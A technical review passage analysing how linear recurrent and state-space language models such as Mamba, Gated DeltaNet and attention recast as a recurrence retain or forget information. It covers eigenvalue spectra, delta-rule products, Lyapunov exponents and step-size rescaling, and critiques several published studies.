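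Multiplying the decay factors also gives the exact retention in Mamba-3, even though its transitions aren't diagonal in real coordinates. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* describes each transition as a decay combined with an input-dependent rotation, applied to pairs of state entries. Rotations within one plane commute, so the decay factors multiply and the angles add. However, a pair no longer has a fixed period, because the total angle depends on which tokens lie between the input and the output.

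### The delta rule

Gated DeltaNet is a widely used model whose transitions don't commute. At each token, the model multiplies its state by α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ). The factor α_t shrinks the whole state, while the delta-rule transition in brackets shrinks only the component along the current key, multiplying it by 1 − β_t.

How much a later token erases therefore depends on the angle between its key and the stored value's key. Take α = β = 1 and suppose the state holds one value, stored under an old key. An identical new key erases the old value completely, while a new key at right angles to the old one leaves it unchanged. At 45 degrees, reading with the old key returns half of the old value, mixed with 71% of the new one. How much of a stored value remains thus depends on the keys that follow it as well as on the number of elapsed steps.

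The order of the keys also matters. Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, again with α = β = 1, and the stored content lies along (0, 1). The content keeps 71% of its length after both updates if (1, 0) comes first, but 50% in the reverse order. Each transition has eigenvalues 0 and 1, but their product has eigenvalues 0 and ½, so the product's eigenvalues can't be found by multiplying those of the individual transitions.

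In 128 dimensions, with β = 1 and α = 1, every transition has one eigenvalue of zero and 127 of one, which correspond to time constants of zero and infinity. The squared overlap between a random key and any stored direction averages 1/128, so after 128 random updates, reading with the original key returns an average of 37% of the stored value. The typical length of what remains is larger, at 61%, because part of it has moved into directions that reading with the original key doesn't recover. Real keys aren't random, and if a long passage repeatedly uses a few keys orthogonal to the stored one, the stored value doesn't fade at all.

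The same property makes the delta rule slow to clear a state. Each update can erase only one direction, so emptying a state with 128 key dimensions takes at least 128 updates. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, a 2026 comparison of gating designs, classes DeltaNet, the version without α_t, as weakly selective because its transition doesn't allow fast forgetting. In the version with α_t, setting α_t close to zero clears the whole state in one step.

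Yang and colleagues compared the three designs at 1.3 billion parameters on retrieval tasks of increasing length. The scores are percentages.

| Model | What the transition can do | Passkey, 8,000 tokens | Number in a longer text, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | shrink the whole state | 30.4 | 56.2 |
| DeltaNet | erase along one key | 98.8 | 18.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | both | 91.8 | 92.2 |

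DeltaNet has no uniform decay, and its passkey score hardly changes between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. It does much worse than Mamba-2 on the second task. Yang and colleagues attribute DeltaNet's weaknesses to its inability to clear outdated content quickly. A timescale computed from uniform decay alone would rank DeltaNet first on both tasks.

In Gated DeltaNet the α factors are plain numbers, so they can be taken out of the product:

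(α_(j+1) ⋯ α_t) × (I − β_(j+1) k_(j+1) k_(j+1)ᵀ) ⋯ (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

The first part has an ordinary retention curve, and Feng and colleagues' e-folding time describes only this part. They state that it excludes interference from later inputs. The second part can never lengthen a stored vector when β is between zero and one, so the curve is an upper limit on what survives. KDA and GDN2, two related models in which each key dimension has its own decay factor, can't be separated this way. Their decay matrices don't generally commute with the delta-rule transitions, so only the full product is meaningful.

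Luo and colleagues list the pointwise eigenvalues of Gated DeltaNet as real numbers between zero and one and argue that models of this kind can't represent oscillations. The argument extends to many steps of Mamba, because products of positive numbers are positive. It doesn't extend to many steps of Gated DeltaNet, because the product of its transition matrices can have a negative eigenvalue. For example, in two dimensions with α = β = 1, three keys spaced 60 degrees apart give a product with an eigenvalue of −1/8, so repeating these keys in a cycle flips the sign of the remaining state on each pass.

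### Singular values of the product

When eigenvalues can't be multiplied, we have to multiply the transition matrices first and then analyse their product. Its singular values are the natural replacement for the retention product. The largest and smallest singular values are the greatest and least factors by which the transitions between two steps can scale any state. For diagonal transitions, the singular values are the absolute values of the retention products, so nothing is lost by using them in every case.

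The product NM of the two alternating matrices has singular values of 4 and 0, so one direction grows fourfold and the other vanishes. In the example of two keys at 45 degrees, the singular values are 0.71 and 0. A single retention figure is inadequate when the singular values differ widely. If the largest is 0.9 and the smallest is 0.001, the layer keeps most of what was stored along one direction of the state and almost nothing along another.

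The calculation takes more operations than it does for diagonal models. Multiplying a matrix P by a general d-by-d transition takes about 2d³ operations per token, or 4.2 million at d = 128. With a delta-rule transition, it takes only about 4d² operations, or 66,000, because the multiplication reduces to subtracting β(Pk)kᵀ from P. Yang and colleagues write the product of these transitions as the identity minus a sum of one term per token, which runs faster on graphics processors because it replaces many small updates with a few large matrix multiplications. Finding the singular values then takes on the order of d³ operations for each lag.

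With delta-rule transitions, each starting token also requires its own pass. For diagonal transitions, one running sum gives the retention between any two tokens by subtraction. But a delta-rule transition with β = 1 irreversibly erases a direction, so the product from token 500 to token 900 can't be recovered from the products that start at token 1.

Often we only need to know about one stored item, so we can follow a single vector. We start with the item's key, apply each later transition to it, and record the vector's length. This takes about 4d operations per token, or 512 at d = 128. The vector's component along the eventual query shows how much of the stored value the layer will read back. Averaging over many stored items and texts gives a retention curve for the delta rule.

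### Lyapunov exponents

The long-run counterpart of the eigenvalue's logarithm is the Lyapunov exponent. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, define the largest one as

λ_max = lim (1/T) ln ‖A_T ⋯ A_1‖

where T, the number of steps, tends to infinity and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. The other singular values give the remaining exponents in the same way. A negative exponent corresponds to a time constant of −1/λ_max steps. For a fixed matrix, λ_max equals the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue magnitude, so the definition includes the ordinary time constant as a special case.

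For one Mamba mode, the exponent is the mean logarithm from earlier, which equals the learned rate times the long-run average of Δ. If the pattern of 99 factors of 0.99 and one of 0.01 repeats forever, the exponent is −0.056 and the time constant is 17.9 steps. For the alternating matrices M and N, the exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the state grows even though the pointwise eigenvalues indicate instant decay.

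Halloran and colleagues prove that the largest exponent is never positive for Mamba and Mamba-2, and argue that rounding errors therefore don't grow exponentially in these layers. To check this, they switched pretrained models from full precision to bfloat16. Accuracy on the question-answering benchmark MMLU changed by an average of 0.48 percentage points in Mamba and 0.41 in Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same data. The theorem doesn't show how long memory lasts, since exponents of −10 and −0.00001 both satisfy it.

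The whole set of exponents shows how many directions have long timescales, which the largest exponent alone does not. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) computed the set for gated networks with nonlinear recurrences and found that the update gate, which controls how quickly the state changes, pushes more of the exponents towards zero. This gives the network long timescales in many directions at once.

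Multiplying out a long product to find the exponents fails in practice, because the numbers overflow or underflow and every column turns towards the direction that decays most slowly. The standard method applies the transitions to a set of perpendicular vectors, makes them perpendicular again every few steps, and adds up the logarithms of how much each one has stretched or shrunk.

| Quantity | What it measures | Diagonal transitions, N modes | Delta rule, d key dimensions |
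|---|---|---|---|
| Retention of one mode or stored vector | share left at a given lag | one addition per token | about 4d operations per token |
| Singular values | range of shares over all directions at a given lag | N additions per token | about 4d² per token, plus order d³ per lag |
| Largest Lyapunov exponent | slowest long-run decay | N additions per token | about 4d per token |
| All Lyapunov exponents | long-run decay in every direction | N additions per token | about 4d² per token, plus order d³ at each re-orthogonalisation |

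An exponent is defined as a limit over an infinite sequence, but a text is finite and its character may change partway through. Exponents estimated for the same head can differ between a code file and a novel, because the two produce different step sizes and keys. An exponent is also an average of logarithms, so it doesn't show where resets occur. It is useful for questions about stability and very long contexts, but calculating how much of a name is retained over the next 200 tokens requires the product of the state transitions over those tokens.

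## What do measured spectra show across tasks, layers and heads?

If the demands of a task shape a model's memory, models trained on different tasks should have different spectra. *Task-Level Insights from Eigenvalues across Sequence Models* (Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues, 2025; revised in 2026 and also titled *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*) tested this on six architectures and five tasks. S4 and the LRU have a fixed recurrence, and Mamba-2 has a gated one. The other three are forms of attention, which has a transition matrix only when rewritten as a recurrence.

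### Attention as a recurrence

For each token i, an attention layer scores every token j so far by comparing the query q_i with the key k_j. It then adds up the values v_j, weighted by their scores, and divides the total by a normaliser η_i. To turn this into a recurrence, one writes each score as a product φ(q_i)ᵀψ(k_j) and keeps the sum of ψ(k_j)v_jᵀ, divided by the current normaliser, as the state h_i. The state then follows

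h_i = (η_(i-1)/η_i) h_(i-1) + ψ(k_i)v_iᵀ/η_i

The transition is a single number, the ratio of two successive normalisers, so all the eigenvalues at a given token are equal.

The three forms of attention differ in how they compute the normaliser η_i. Softmax attention, the standard form, sums exp(q_i·k_j) over all tokens so far. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a simpler function, which keeps the state finite. Norm attention computes η_i from the current token alone, using softplus in the basic version.

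Unlike Mamba's decay factors, these ratios can exceed one. If the normaliser goes from 100 to 10,000 and back to 100, the eigenvalues are 0.01 and then 100. Their product is one, so the second step restores everything the first appeared to erase. In general, the product of the eigenvalues from token j + 1 to token t is η_j/η_t, because the normalisers in between cancel.

Rickenbach and colleagues interpret near-zero eigenvalues in attention as selective forgetting. They also suggest that eigenvalues above one make the dynamics unstable, which might contribute to attention's poor results on long sequences. The cancellation undermines both interpretations. Softmax attention selects tokens by matching queries to keys, and the transition does not include that matching. If attention weights all tokens equally, its eigenvalue at token 100 is 0.99. This would imply a time constant of 99.5 tokens,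 even though the first token counts as much as the latest.

### Spectra on five tasks

Three of the tasks come from the Long Range Arena: ListOps, classifying film reviews from IMDb byte by byte, and classifying CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel. The fourth is multi-query associative recall (MQAR), with 64 key–value pairs in 512 tokens. The fifth is next-token prediction on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Rickenbach and colleagues trained models of two to six layers with four random seeds per setting. The table gives the models' scores for the main seed in percent, except for WikiText, where the score is perplexity (lower is better).

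| Model | CIFAR-10 | IMDb | ListOps | MQAR | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 89.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | below 1.5 | 74.3 |
| LRU | 68.9 | 86.1 | 40.1 | below 1.5 | 60.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 66.6 | 86.8 | 53.9 | above 99 | 40.1 |
| Linear attention | 44.7 | 63.7 | 40.9 | below 1.5 | 39.5 |
| Softmax attention | 32.8 | 62.1 | 39.7 | above 99 | 34.4 |
| Norm attention | 48.7 | 66.4 | 41.5 | below 1.5 | 43.0 |

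The measured eigenvalues were concentrated near one where a task needs long memory, with peaks near zero where selective forgetting helps. On the Long Range Arena tasks, all the models that did well had a prominent peak around one, at least in their first layer. On ListOps, where every token can affect the answer, the eigenvalues stayed away from zero even in the attention models. S4 and the LRU rarely had eigenvalues near zero on any task, and they did worst on WikiText and failed MQAR. Mamba-2 had some eigenvalues near zero and many near one, and it did well on both kinds of task.

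The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. All six models avoided near-zero eigenvalues on ListOps, yet S4 scored 55.5% and softmax attention 39.7%, so avoiding them doesn't explain the difference. On MQAR, linear and norm attention failed even though their eigenvalues vary with the input, as did S4 and the LRU, whose eigenvalues are fixed. A simpler explanation for the gap between fixed and gated models on MQAR is that a fixed recurrence applies the same update to every token, so it can't match a query to a particular key, whatever its decay rates.

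Some of the models were also poorly trained. The LRU scored 40.1% on ListOps, about 20 points below what Orvieto and colleagues reported for the same architecture. Rickenbach and colleagues kept model sizes comparable and didn't optimise the hyperparameters for each model. The LRU's spectrum on ListOps is therefore a poor guide to what the task requires, because the model had not learned the task as well as it could.

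Models with similar spectra can perform very differently. Rickenbach and colleagues examined softmax Transformers that Amos and colleagues had pretrained on a denoising task and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and IMDb. These models scored much higher than the ones trained from scratch, but the spectra of the two groups were very similar. Fine-tuning also hardly changed the spectra. Rickenbach and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model to put its low eigenvalues at the right tokens. A histogram of the eigenvalues can't test this because it discards the positions of the tokens.

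The histograms also count different things in different models. For S4 and the LRU, the bars show the share of modes in each range. For one head of Mamba-2 or attention, they show the share of tokens, since all the eigenvalues at a given token are equal. Suppose S4 and a Mamba-2 head have the same histogram, with 90% of the eigenvalues at 0.999 and 10% near zero. In S4, 90% of the modes have a time constant of about 1,000 steps. In Mamba-2, one token in ten clears the head's whole state, so little survives beyond about ten tokens.

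Rickenbach and colleagues report that S4's eigenvalue magnitudes started mostly between 0.5 and 1 and moved during training to a sharp peak around 1, while the LRU's drifted away from 1 on ListOps and CIFAR-10. Mamba-2 and softmax attention also moved far from their starting spectra, but linear attention largely kept the shape of its own. This is more movement than Guan and colleagues found in S4D. However, Rickenbach and colleagues used wide bins, so a peak around 1 could contain time constants of 100 steps or 10,000, and they acknowledge that finer bins might reveal more. For S4, linking eigenvalues to memory also requires assuming that the eigenvectors are orthonormal, which isn't generally true because its transition matrix is a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank correction.

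The main figures show only one head from each multi-head model. The appendix covers the other heads and three more seeds, and Rickenbach and colleagues say these results support the same conclusions.

### Changing the architecture

Rickenbach and colleagues then modified the models and measured the spectra again. Keeping the task the same while changing the rest of the model separates the task's influence from the architecture's.

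| Change | Effect on the eigenvalues | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Output gate added to attention | fewer near zero on IMDb, more near zero on ListOps | higher for all attention models on ListOps, lower for softmax and linear attention on CIFAR-10 |
| Short convolution added to attention | more near zero, fewer near one | higher for all attention models on IMDb, and for linear and norm attention on MQAR |
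| Exponential normaliser in norm attention, in place of softplus | more near zero | much lower on CIFAR-10 |
| Fixed step size in Mamba-2 | all close to one | similar to S4 on ListOps |

On IMDb, adding an output gate moved the eigenvalues away from zero. Rickenbach and colleagues conclude that with an explicit gate, the recurrence no longer needs to do the gating. On ListOps, the gate moved the eigenvalues toward zero, and scores rose even though forgetting should do the most harm on that task. Rickenbach and colleagues don't explain this, but suggest that the gated model's eigenvalues may have little influence on performance and drift freely. If so, the same could be true of other spectra in the study.

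On IMDb, the convolution moved the eigenvalues towards zero, whereas the gate moved them away from it. Classifying the reviews requires the same information in either case, so the spectrum can't depend only on the task. This fits Rickenbach and colleagues' broader claim that the parts of a block divide the work, with the convolution reducing how much information the recurrence has to retain.

On MQAR, the division also depends on depth. In a two-layer softmax model, the first layer had more eigenvalues that suggest retention, and the second had more near zero. One-layer softmax attention and Mamba-2 models both failed the task without a convolution and learned it when a convolution was added. Rickenbach and colleagues conclude that the convolution took over memory retention and the recurrence only did gating. But a filter a few tokens wide can't store 64 pairs over 512 tokens. The convolution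 probably helps by combining each key with the value next to it, which makes the pair available as a single item.

Changing the normaliser in norm attention is the most direct intervention on the eigenvalues. If the normaliser's input rises from 0 to 3 between two tokens, the eigenvalue is 0.05 with an exponential, 0.23 with softplus and 0.52 with a sigmoid, so the choice of function largely fixes the spectrum before training. The trained spectra followed this order and mostly kept their initial shapes, except for the exponential version on ListOps, where the eigenvalues could move towards 1. The exponential version's drop in score on CIFAR-10 is consistent with harmful forgetting, but the function also rescales the layer's output at every token, and that alone could lower the score.

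For the last variant, Rickenbach and colleagues fixed the step size that sets Mamba-2's decay, so the input could affect only what the model writes to its state and reads from it. The eigenvalues stayed close to one and, in finer plots, moved only slightly during training. On ListOps, ordinary Mamba-2 was already within two points of S4, and the variant scored similarly. This suggests that the task gains little from a decay that depends on the input, but it doesn't show that fixing the decay improved the model's memory.

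### Removing pixels by eigenvalue

Rickenbach and colleagues went beyond histograms with an occlusion test that uses the eigenvalue at each position. They used a norm-attention model with a convolution, which classified 61.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. From the correctly classified images, they drew a sample balanced across the ten classes (890 images according to the main text, 790 according to the appendix). They masked pixels with low eigenvalues in the first layer, pixels with eigenvalues close to one in all the first layer's heads, or random pixels. For each image, they masked the same number of pixels under all three criteria, using grey, white, black or the inverted pixel value.

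Rickenbach and colleagues found that masking pixels with low eigenvalues caused few errors, while masking pixels with eigenvalues near one caused many more, whichever mask they used. They associate the low-eigenvalue pixels with forgetting and those near one with remembering. The eigenvalues therefore carry information about which pixels affect the model's output.

In norm attention, the eigenvalue at pixel i is η_(i-1)/η_i, and the layer divides its whole output at pixel i by η_i. A low eigenvalue therefore means that the normaliser has just risen, which scales down the output at that pixel. The pixel's key and value still reach all later positions, where other normalisers apply, so a low eigenvalue doesn't show that the model forgets the pixel. The normaliser works like an output gate that turns down unimportant positions, which would explain the low eigenvalues without any loss of memory.

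The two groups of pixels may also differ in how smooth the image is around them. An eigenvalue close to one requires similar normalisers at neighbouring pixels, which is likely in smooth parts of an image. Masking a smooth region creates new edges, which could confuse the classifier. Repeating the test on Mamba-2, whose eigenvalues do set the decay of the state, would be more informative about memory.

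### Step sizes and layers in Mamba

In language, the tokens at which a model clears its state may follow the structure of the text. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* compares the step sizes, Δ, of Mamba models with 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters to the time people spend on each word in two datasets. In Natural Stories, 181 people read ten stories one word at a time, pressing a key to continue. In OneStop, an eye tracker recorded 180 people reading 30 articles. For each layer, the paper averages Δ over all channels and uses it to predict reading times.

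On Natural Stories, Δ from the best layer explained 18% of the variance in reading times for the smaller model and 22% for the larger one. Surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, explained 21% when computed with the language model GPT-2. Known factors such as word length and frequency account for much of the same variance. Once the regression included these factors and GPT-2 surprisal, Δ added at most about one percentage point in the smaller model, although its effect remained statistically significant in 8 of the 24 layers. On OneStop, no layer explained more than 4% on its own.

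In most layers, Δ peaks at the start of a sentence, falls as the sentence continues, and rises again where one large grammatical unit ends and another begins. Since a large Δ overwrites the state, these layers partly clear their memory between sentences. If Δ were 1 at the first word of each sentence and negligible elsewhere, a mode with a = −1 would keep 37% of its content from one sentence to the next and less than 1% after five sentences. Its memory would decay with the number of sentences, regardless of their length.

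Layers 16 and 17 of the smaller model, counted from zero, differ from the others because they react less to sentence boundaries and their step sizes shrink as the story goes on. They are also by far the best predictors of reading times on Natural Stories. The researchers suggest that these layers maintain information about the whole story.

To test the suggestion, they switched off the recurrence in one layer at a time by keeping its state at zero, then gave the model a passkey task. Each input began with a six-digit number, followed by filler sentences, and ended by asking for the number. Inputs were 600 to 1,000 tokens long, and they ran 1,000 at each length. Accuracy dropped notably when they switched off layer 0, 7, 13, 16 or 17. Without layer 0 or layer 17, the model never succeeded, even at 600 tokens. Without layer 16, accuracy was only in the 10% range at 800 tokens.

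These layers are necessary for the task, but zeroing the state removes information from the previous word as well as from 600 tokens ago. The researchers acknowledge that the layers may be essential for processing text in general. Placing the passkey 20 tokens before the question would help to test this. If the model then succeeded without layer 17, the layer would matter specifically for long distances.

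The researchers also cite the eigenvalues of exp(A), the transition at step size Δ = 1, as evidence of long retention. The distribution of these eigenvalues across the whole model peaks near zero, while layers 16 and 17 have a larger share near 0.5. But at that step size, an eigenvalue of 0.5 means a time constant of only 1.4 tokens. For a mode with this eigenvalue to keep 10% of a passkey over 600 tokens, Δ would have to average about 0.0055 or less, so its long memory would come from Δ.

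| Eigenvalue of exp(A) | Step size | Share kept per token | Time constant (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.993 | 144 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.993 | 145 |

The plot also doesn't compare the eigenvalues with the starting values of A. Mamba's default rates with 16 modes per channel are −1 to −16, so the eigenvalues of exp(A) start at 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and so on, with 14 of the 16 below 0.05. The peak near zero is therefore present before training. An eigenvalue of 0.5 is above the highest starting value, so training must have slowed that mode, but a change from a = −1 to a = −0.69 lengthens the time constant by only 44% at the same step size.

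Training can move the rates much further than that. In the single-author preprint *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures*, Chae (2026) examined the published weights of Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers and 16 modes per channel. The learned rates ranged from about 0.00001 to above 10,000. Their distributions were similar in all the layers, differing most among the few slowest modes. In this model at least, a plot of A alone gives little information about how the layers differ in function.

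At layer 24, Chae also multiplied the rates by the step sizes that occurred on real text, which gives the decay per token. These products ranged from about 10⁻⁷ to above 10⁴, and the step sizes were mostly small. The slow end has little practical meaning for these texts, which were at most 512 tokens long, because any mode whose rate stays at or below 0.0001 per token keeps at least 95% of its content over 512 tokens. The distribution also pools all tokens and modes, so it doesn't show whether the same mode stays slow from one token to the next.

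### Fast and slow heads

Measuring how long a head retains its state requires multiplying the decay factors along the text. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (Wang, 2026), another single-author preprint, does this for a one-layer language model with 130 million parameters. The model revises a vector of 2,496 numbers at every token. It also has a matrix memory with 15 architecturally identical heads, which it updates by a gated delta rule like that of Gated DeltaNet. The model's perplexity on web text was 18.1, compared with 16.1 for a 12-layer Transformer and 15.3 for a 10-layer Gated DeltaNet of the same size.

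For each head, Wang computed a retention curve on held-out text and found the lag at which it falls to 1/e. The paper calls this lag a half-life, although it corresponds to a time constant. The lag was 1 to 3 tokens for six heads and 5 to 322 tokens for the other nine. Wang describes these groups as a fast pool and a slow pool that emerged without being designed.

The measured timescales fit a continuous range about as well as they fit two pools of fast and slow heads. The slowest fast head has a timescale of 3 tokens and the fastest slow head has one of 5, while timescales among the slow heads vary by a factor of 64. The heads may also have differed before training, since gated layers often start with step sizes drawn from a wide range, such as Mamba's 0.001 to 0.1. We would need the initial retention curves to tell how much of the spread training produced.

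As in Gated DeltaNet, the curves are only an upper limit on retention, because they leave out what the delta rule erases. They also do not show that the model uses what the slow heads retain. A version with no matrix memory had a perplexity of 23.5, so the memory as a whole clearly helps. Removing the slow and fast heads separately would show which of them help, but Wang did not run this test and trained only one seed.

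The cosine similarity between state vectors can also overestimate memory. In Wang's measurement, vectors 1,500 tokens apart still had a similarity of about 0.65, but most of it came from a constant component that is present at every token and decodes to common words such as "the" and "and". After Wang subtracted each sequence's mean, the similarity was 0.31 at a lag of one token and about zero by 256 tokens. The vector therefore loses any measurable trace of specific content in less time than the slowest head's time constant of 322 tokens.

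### The spectrum of a whole block

The spectra so far describe the recurrence, or attention rewritten as a recurrence. Chae also measured the spectrum of a complete Mamba block, including its projections, convolution, gate and residual connection. This spectrum consists of the eigenvalues of the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For each eigenvalue ζ with magnitude below one, Chae defines a relaxation rate of −ln|ζ|.

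The relaxation rate has the same form as a mode's decay rate, but it is measured per block rather than per token, because the Jacobian describes one pass from a block's input to its output, while a recurrence applies its transition once per token. A relaxation rate of 0.01 would mean that a disturbance takes 100 passes through the same block to shrink to 1/e of its original size. In the model, a disturbance passes once through each of 48 different blocks.

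The Jacobian's eigenvalues also leave out the influence of earlier tokens on later ones. No output depends on future tokens, so the Jacobian is block triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of the blocks on its diagonal. Each diagonal block contains the derivatives of one token's output with respect to the same token's input. For two tokens with one number each, the Jacobian might be

J = [0.9, 0; c, 0.9]

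where c is the effect of the first token on the second. Both eigenvalues are 0.9 whether c is zero or 100. The shift register's eigenvalues miss its memory for the same reason. Earlier tokens affect the diagonal blocks only indirectly, by setting the state at which the derivatives are taken.

Chae uses this triangular structure to compute the spectrum efficiently, and notes that the whole-block rates are distinct from those of the recurrence. At layer 24, the relaxation rates ranged from about 10⁻⁷ to 10. Between 0.0001 and 0.05, their density followed a power law λ^β, where λ here denotes the relaxation rate, with β close to −0.17 for sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Earlier measurements on Pythia-410M, a Transformer, gave values around −0.1. Chae concludes that both architectures develop similar long-memory dynamics, with a memory kernel that falls roughly as t^(−0.83) in Mamba.

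In this kernel, t counts passes through a block, so the kernel doesn't describe how long Mamba remembers a token. The fitted rates correspond to time constants of 20 to 10,000 passes, and most of that range is far beyond the model's 48 blocks. Each additional token only adds another set of same-token eigenvalues to the sample, so the exponent's stability for longer sequences isn't strong evidence of long memory either.

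Residual connections could account for much of the similarity between the architectures. With one, each eigenvalue of a block is 1 + ε, where ε comes from the rest of the block. For small ε, the relaxation rate is approximately −Re(ε). If the real parts of ε are spread smoothly around zero, the density of slow rates is nearly constant, which gives a β close to zero. Both Mamba and Transformers have residual connections, so they could produce nearly flat spectra even if their memories had nothing in common. One could test this explanation by subtracting the identity matrix from each diagonal block and comparing the remaining eigenvalues.

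## Does changing the decay rates change what a model remembers?

Changing a model's decay rates before or after training reliably changes its behaviour. Showing that memory is responsible is harder, because a new decay rate also changes how large the state grows, and some methods change how strongly each token enters the state. Experiments that adjust the rates themselves come closer to a causal test than the passkey knockouts and the fixed-step Mamba-2, which each removed a whole mechanism.

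### Failure beyond the training length

Many of these experiments began as attempts to fix a model's shortcomings. Mamba accepts inputs of any length but does badly on inputs much longer than those in its training data. In *DeciMamba*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the accumulated step size. They fine-tuned a Mamba model with 130 million parameters to find a five-digit passkey in 2,000 tokens of text, then gave it longer inputs. In layer 17, information from the first tokens reached the end of a 2,000-token input but not the end of a 16,000-token one.

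If the step sizes in a layer add up to 1 over 2,000 tokens, a mode with a = −1 keeps 37% of the first token's contribution. At the same average step size, the sum over 16,000 tokens is 8, and the mode keeps 0.03%. Training on short inputs does not push the model toward smaller steps.

Ben-Kish and colleagues report, however, that the sum of the step sizes grew linearly with input length in most layers but exponentially in layers 16 and 17, so the average step size in those two layers must have risen on longer inputs. They also found that the step sizes in layer 16 marked the passkey's position but became noisy beyond about 10,000 tokens. Long inputs therefore disrupt the gates as well as adding steps over which they act.

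### Methods that act on the step size

DeciMamba shortens the sequence instead of slowing the decay. In the layers that draw on the most distant tokens, it averages each token's Δ over the channels and keeps only the tokens with the largest averages. The small model found passkeys in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with DeciMamba, compared with 16,000 without it. In another test, models trained to pick the right document out of 11 had to pick it out of 100. The ordinary model scored 5.7% and the DeciMamba version 37.0%.

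Discarding a token removes its contribution to the decay. In the example above, suppose the 2,000 tokens with the largest steps account for 3 of the accumulated 8. Discarding the other 14,000 raises the share that survives from 0.03% to 5%. But it also removes everything those tokens would have written to the state and shortens the sequence to the training length. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

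An ablation suggests that decay is only part of the explanation. Ben-Kish and colleagues found that their selection rule gave better perplexity on long inputs than random selection. Random selection removes more of the accumulated step size, because it also discards tokens with large steps. If only the amount of decay mattered, random selection should have done at least as well.

Lu and colleagues describe two related methods. LongMamba removes tokens whose step size Δ is below a threshold, so they no longer add to the decay. MambaExtend keeps every token but multiplies Δ in each layer by a constant, which it calibrates on a few samples without changing the model's weights. A constant below one slows the decay, yet some calibrated constants were above one and the models still did better on long inputs. Lu and colleagues note that the original explanation, vanishing memory, doesn't account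 for this.

### The argument for rescaling A

In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu and colleagues argue that the problem lies in A. They plotted the eigenvalues of exp(−A), where A is positive, for all 48 layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model. Each layer has some eigenvalues near one and some near zero, although these were computed at Δ = 1 rather than with each token's Δ. They still argue that on long inputs the large eigenvalues make the state explode and the small ones make it vanish.

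As evidence, they measured the largest and smallest state norms (lengths of the state vector) across the model's layers. The table gives their results for PG19, a collection of books, and the unmodified model's perplexity on the same dataset.

| Input length (tokens) | Largest norm | Smallest norm | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 159 | 0.0033 | not reported |
| 2K | 161 | 0.0014 | 9.5 |
| 4K | 166 | 0.0050 | 10.5 |
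| 8K | 876 | 0.0004 | 25.5 |
| 16K | 1,241 | 0.0005 | 116 |
| 32K | 1,202 | 0.0003 | 634 |
| 64K | 1,243 | 0.0002 | 1,479 |

The largest norm grows fivefold between 4K and 8K, too fast for slow decay alone to explain. The state after 8K tokens is what remains of the state after 4K tokens, plus what the second 4K tokens added. If the inputs and gates behave the same way in both halves, the typical norm can at most double. Something in the inputs or gates must have changed, as it did in Ben-Kish and colleagues' passkey model. A large state may contribute to the failure, but its size doesn't track how badly the model fails, since the norm stops growing at about 16K while the perplexity rises more than tenfold between 16K and 64K.

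Lu and colleagues also support their argument with a theorem, which contains an error. Their proof starts from the correct variance of a single mode, σ²/(1 − λ²) for independent inputs of variance σ². It then averages over eigenvalues spread evenly between λ_min and λ_max, which requires the integral of 1/(1 − λ²). The paper gives the value as

½ ln[(1 − λ_min²)/(1 − λ_max²)]

but this is the integral of λ/(1 − λ²). The correct antiderivative is ½ ln[(1 + λ)/(1 − λ)]. In Mamba-2, where everything in a given state shares one eigenvalue, the error amounts to an extra factor of λ:

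| λ | Correct variance, with σ² = 1 | Variance under the paper's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 49.7 |

As λ goes to zero, the paper's expression for the variance goes to zero, but the true variance tends to σ². A mode with λ = 0 holds the latest input at full strength and nothing older, so its state doesn't vanish, and it behaves the same way at token 64,000 as at token 10. The theorem therefore gives no reason to enlarge small eigenvalues, and the shrinking minimum norm in the measurements needs another explanation, such as weaker writes to the state.

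The claim about large eigenvalues still holds, because the two formulas nearly agree for them. A more general theorem in the paper's appendix also has the correct form. But a mode with λ = 0.99 reaches 98% of its final variance within 200 tokens. Under steady inputs, a mode's variance can grow much beyond the training length only if its time constant is comparable to that length or longer.

### Scaling A and scaling Δ

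Multiplying a or Δ by s changes the decay in the same way, but under Mamba's simplified write rule, scaling Δ also multiplies every write by s. Because the recurrence is linear, scaling Δ produces a state exactly s times as large as scaling a does, provided the layer receives the same inputs.

The next table shows this for a mode that starts with a = −1 and Δ = 0.01 and receives independent inputs. It gives write strength and state size relative to the unmodified mode.

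| Change | Time constant (tokens) | Write strength | Typical state size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Halve a | 200 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Halve Δ | 200 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Double a | 50 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Double Δ | 50 | 2 | 1.42 |

In their first experiment, Lu and colleagues multiplied either A or Δ by 2 or 3 in every layer, without any training. They measured perplexity on ProofPile, a collection of mathematical texts, at lengths from 2K to 128K tokens. Scaling A gave much lower perplexity than scaling Δ. The decay in the first layer was identical either way, so the difference must have started with the stronger writes that scaling Δ also causes. The experiment therefore can't show that A is the better way to control memory.

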